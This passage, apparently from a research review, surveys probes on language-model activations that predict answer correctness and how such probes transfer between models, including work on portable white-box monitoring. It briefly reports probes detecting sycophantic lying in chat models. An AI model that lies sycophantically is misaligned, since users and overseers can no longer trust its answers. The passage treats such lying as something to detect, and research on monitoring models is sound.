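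The best token position depended on the benchmark. With a difference-of-means probe and a plain prompt, averaging the activations over the whole program gave 71% to 77% on BigCodeBench, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, with 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for the average. A probe trained with a prompt that mentioned correctness often did much worse when the test prompt didn't mention it. Using the difference of means rather than a direction from PCA was the only choice that helped on both benchmarks.

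The source of the training programs mattered most on BigCodeBench. These accuracies are averages over all the ways of extracting the direction:

| Training programs | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Same benchmark | 52% | 50% |
| MBPP+ (another benchmark) | 35% | 43% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 22% | 42% |

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried to isolate correctness by making one small change to a correct program, such as replacing a + b with a − b. Directions trained on these pairs separated new pairs of the same kind well. But on BigCodeBench they picked the correct program only 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for directions trained on models' own failed attempts. Choosing a better layer raised the 19.6% to 32.9%. On HumanEval the gap was much smaller, at 47.6% compared with 52.8%. Detecting a small edit to a correct program seems to be a different problem from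 recognizing a model's own failed attempt. All the benchmarks use Python, so the experiments don't show whether the signal carries over to other programming languages.

### The same pattern in other models

Many studies repeat their experiment in several models but usually train a new probe for each. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) trained separate probes for four models that read images. Each problem showed a grid of cards with prices, weights and other properties, and the model had to choose a set that met every condition. With eight cards, the models gave a valid answer only 5.75% to 12.5% of the time, although they could usually find the right cards from a description.

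At the last prompt token, one kind of probe predicted whether a given card belonged to the solution, and another predicted whether the model's answer would be valid. With eight cards shown as images, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 for card membership and 0.52 to 0.61 for answer validity. With the same information given as text, it was 0.70 to 0.75 for card membership and 0.55 to 0.60 for answer validity. In all four models, parts of the solution were easier to decode than answer correctness.

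The amount of data may account for some of this difference. Each probe had 400 problems. Every solution uses three of the eight cards, so a given card was a positive case about 150 times on average. Answers to the image prompts provided only 23 to 50 positive cases. Dai and colleagues trained and tested probes separately for each number of cards, so a probe could not succeed just by counting them. They did not test any probe on a task or model other than the one it was trained on, so the study shows only that the pattern recurs.

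### Moving one probe to another model

Probes transfer most easily between models when one model was trained from the other. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), a truth probe trained on the base version of Mistral 7B also worked on the instruction-tuned version. It was 95.8% accurate on statements about cities, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the instruction-tuned version itself, and 88.8% accurate on translations, compared with 84.1%. Further training can still change how the directions for different tasks relate to each other. Ying and colleagues found that probes for ordinary truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions.

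Unrelated models present a more basic problem. Their activations may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one model has no particular connection with the 500th in the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided this by describing each activation through its angles to those of 300 reference questions, which they call anchors. For a question x and anchor a_k, the kth number is

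R_k(x) = arccos( g(x) · g(a_k) / (|g(x)| |g(a_k)|) )

where g joins the activations from all layers at the last prompt token into one long vector. Every model sees the same anchors, so each question becomes a list of 300 angles that a probe from another model can read. The new model needs no labels.

The six models tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the probe's AUROC for predicting the right option on four-option questions. The last column gives the share of the probe's advantage over chance that remained after transfer.

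| Questions | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.986 | 0.979 | 99% |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.933 | 97% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.841 | 0.735 | 69% |

These strong results are for option correctness. The activation at the last prompt token also predicts which option the model will choose, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 in the same study. When a model is usually right, a probe can therefore find the right option by detecting the model's choice. The results on SciQ and MMLU may mostly show that the models represent the chosen letter in compatible ways. Models tend to make more mistakes on TruthfulQA, where the moved probe lost almost a third of its advantage.

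Bakker and Louizos also predicted from the first 128 tokens whether solutions to mathematics problems would be correct. Within one model, the angles gave an AUROC of 0.818, compared with 0.779 for ordinary activations. Across all their tasks, which include safety monitoring, probes moved to another model kept at least 85% of their advantage on average. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the property. When transfer succeeds for answer correctness, the probe may be detecting problems that are hard for most models. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that problem difficulty also explained their results.

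Another approach is to learn a matrix M that turns model B's activations into approximations of model A's. The researcher runs both models on the same ordinary text and fits M to the pairs of activations. A probe w_A from model A then scores an activation h_B by

w_A · (M h_B) = (Mᵀ w_A) · h_B

so Mᵀ w_A is a ready-made probe for model B. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) sets out this method with 12,800 pieces of text from Wikipedia. One might expect the probe to transfer best when M reproduces the activations most accurately, but *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that a better match between models does not mean better transfer. A likely reason is that correctness accounts for little of the variation in activations. A matrix could reproduce 99% of that variation and still lose the 1% that the probe needs.

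Only a few of these transfer results come from models with 70 billion parameters, and none come from larger models. The number comparisons in Llama 2 suggest that size can affect transfer, since the probe that was almost always wrong in the 13-billion-parameter model performed at about chance in the 70-billion-parameter one.
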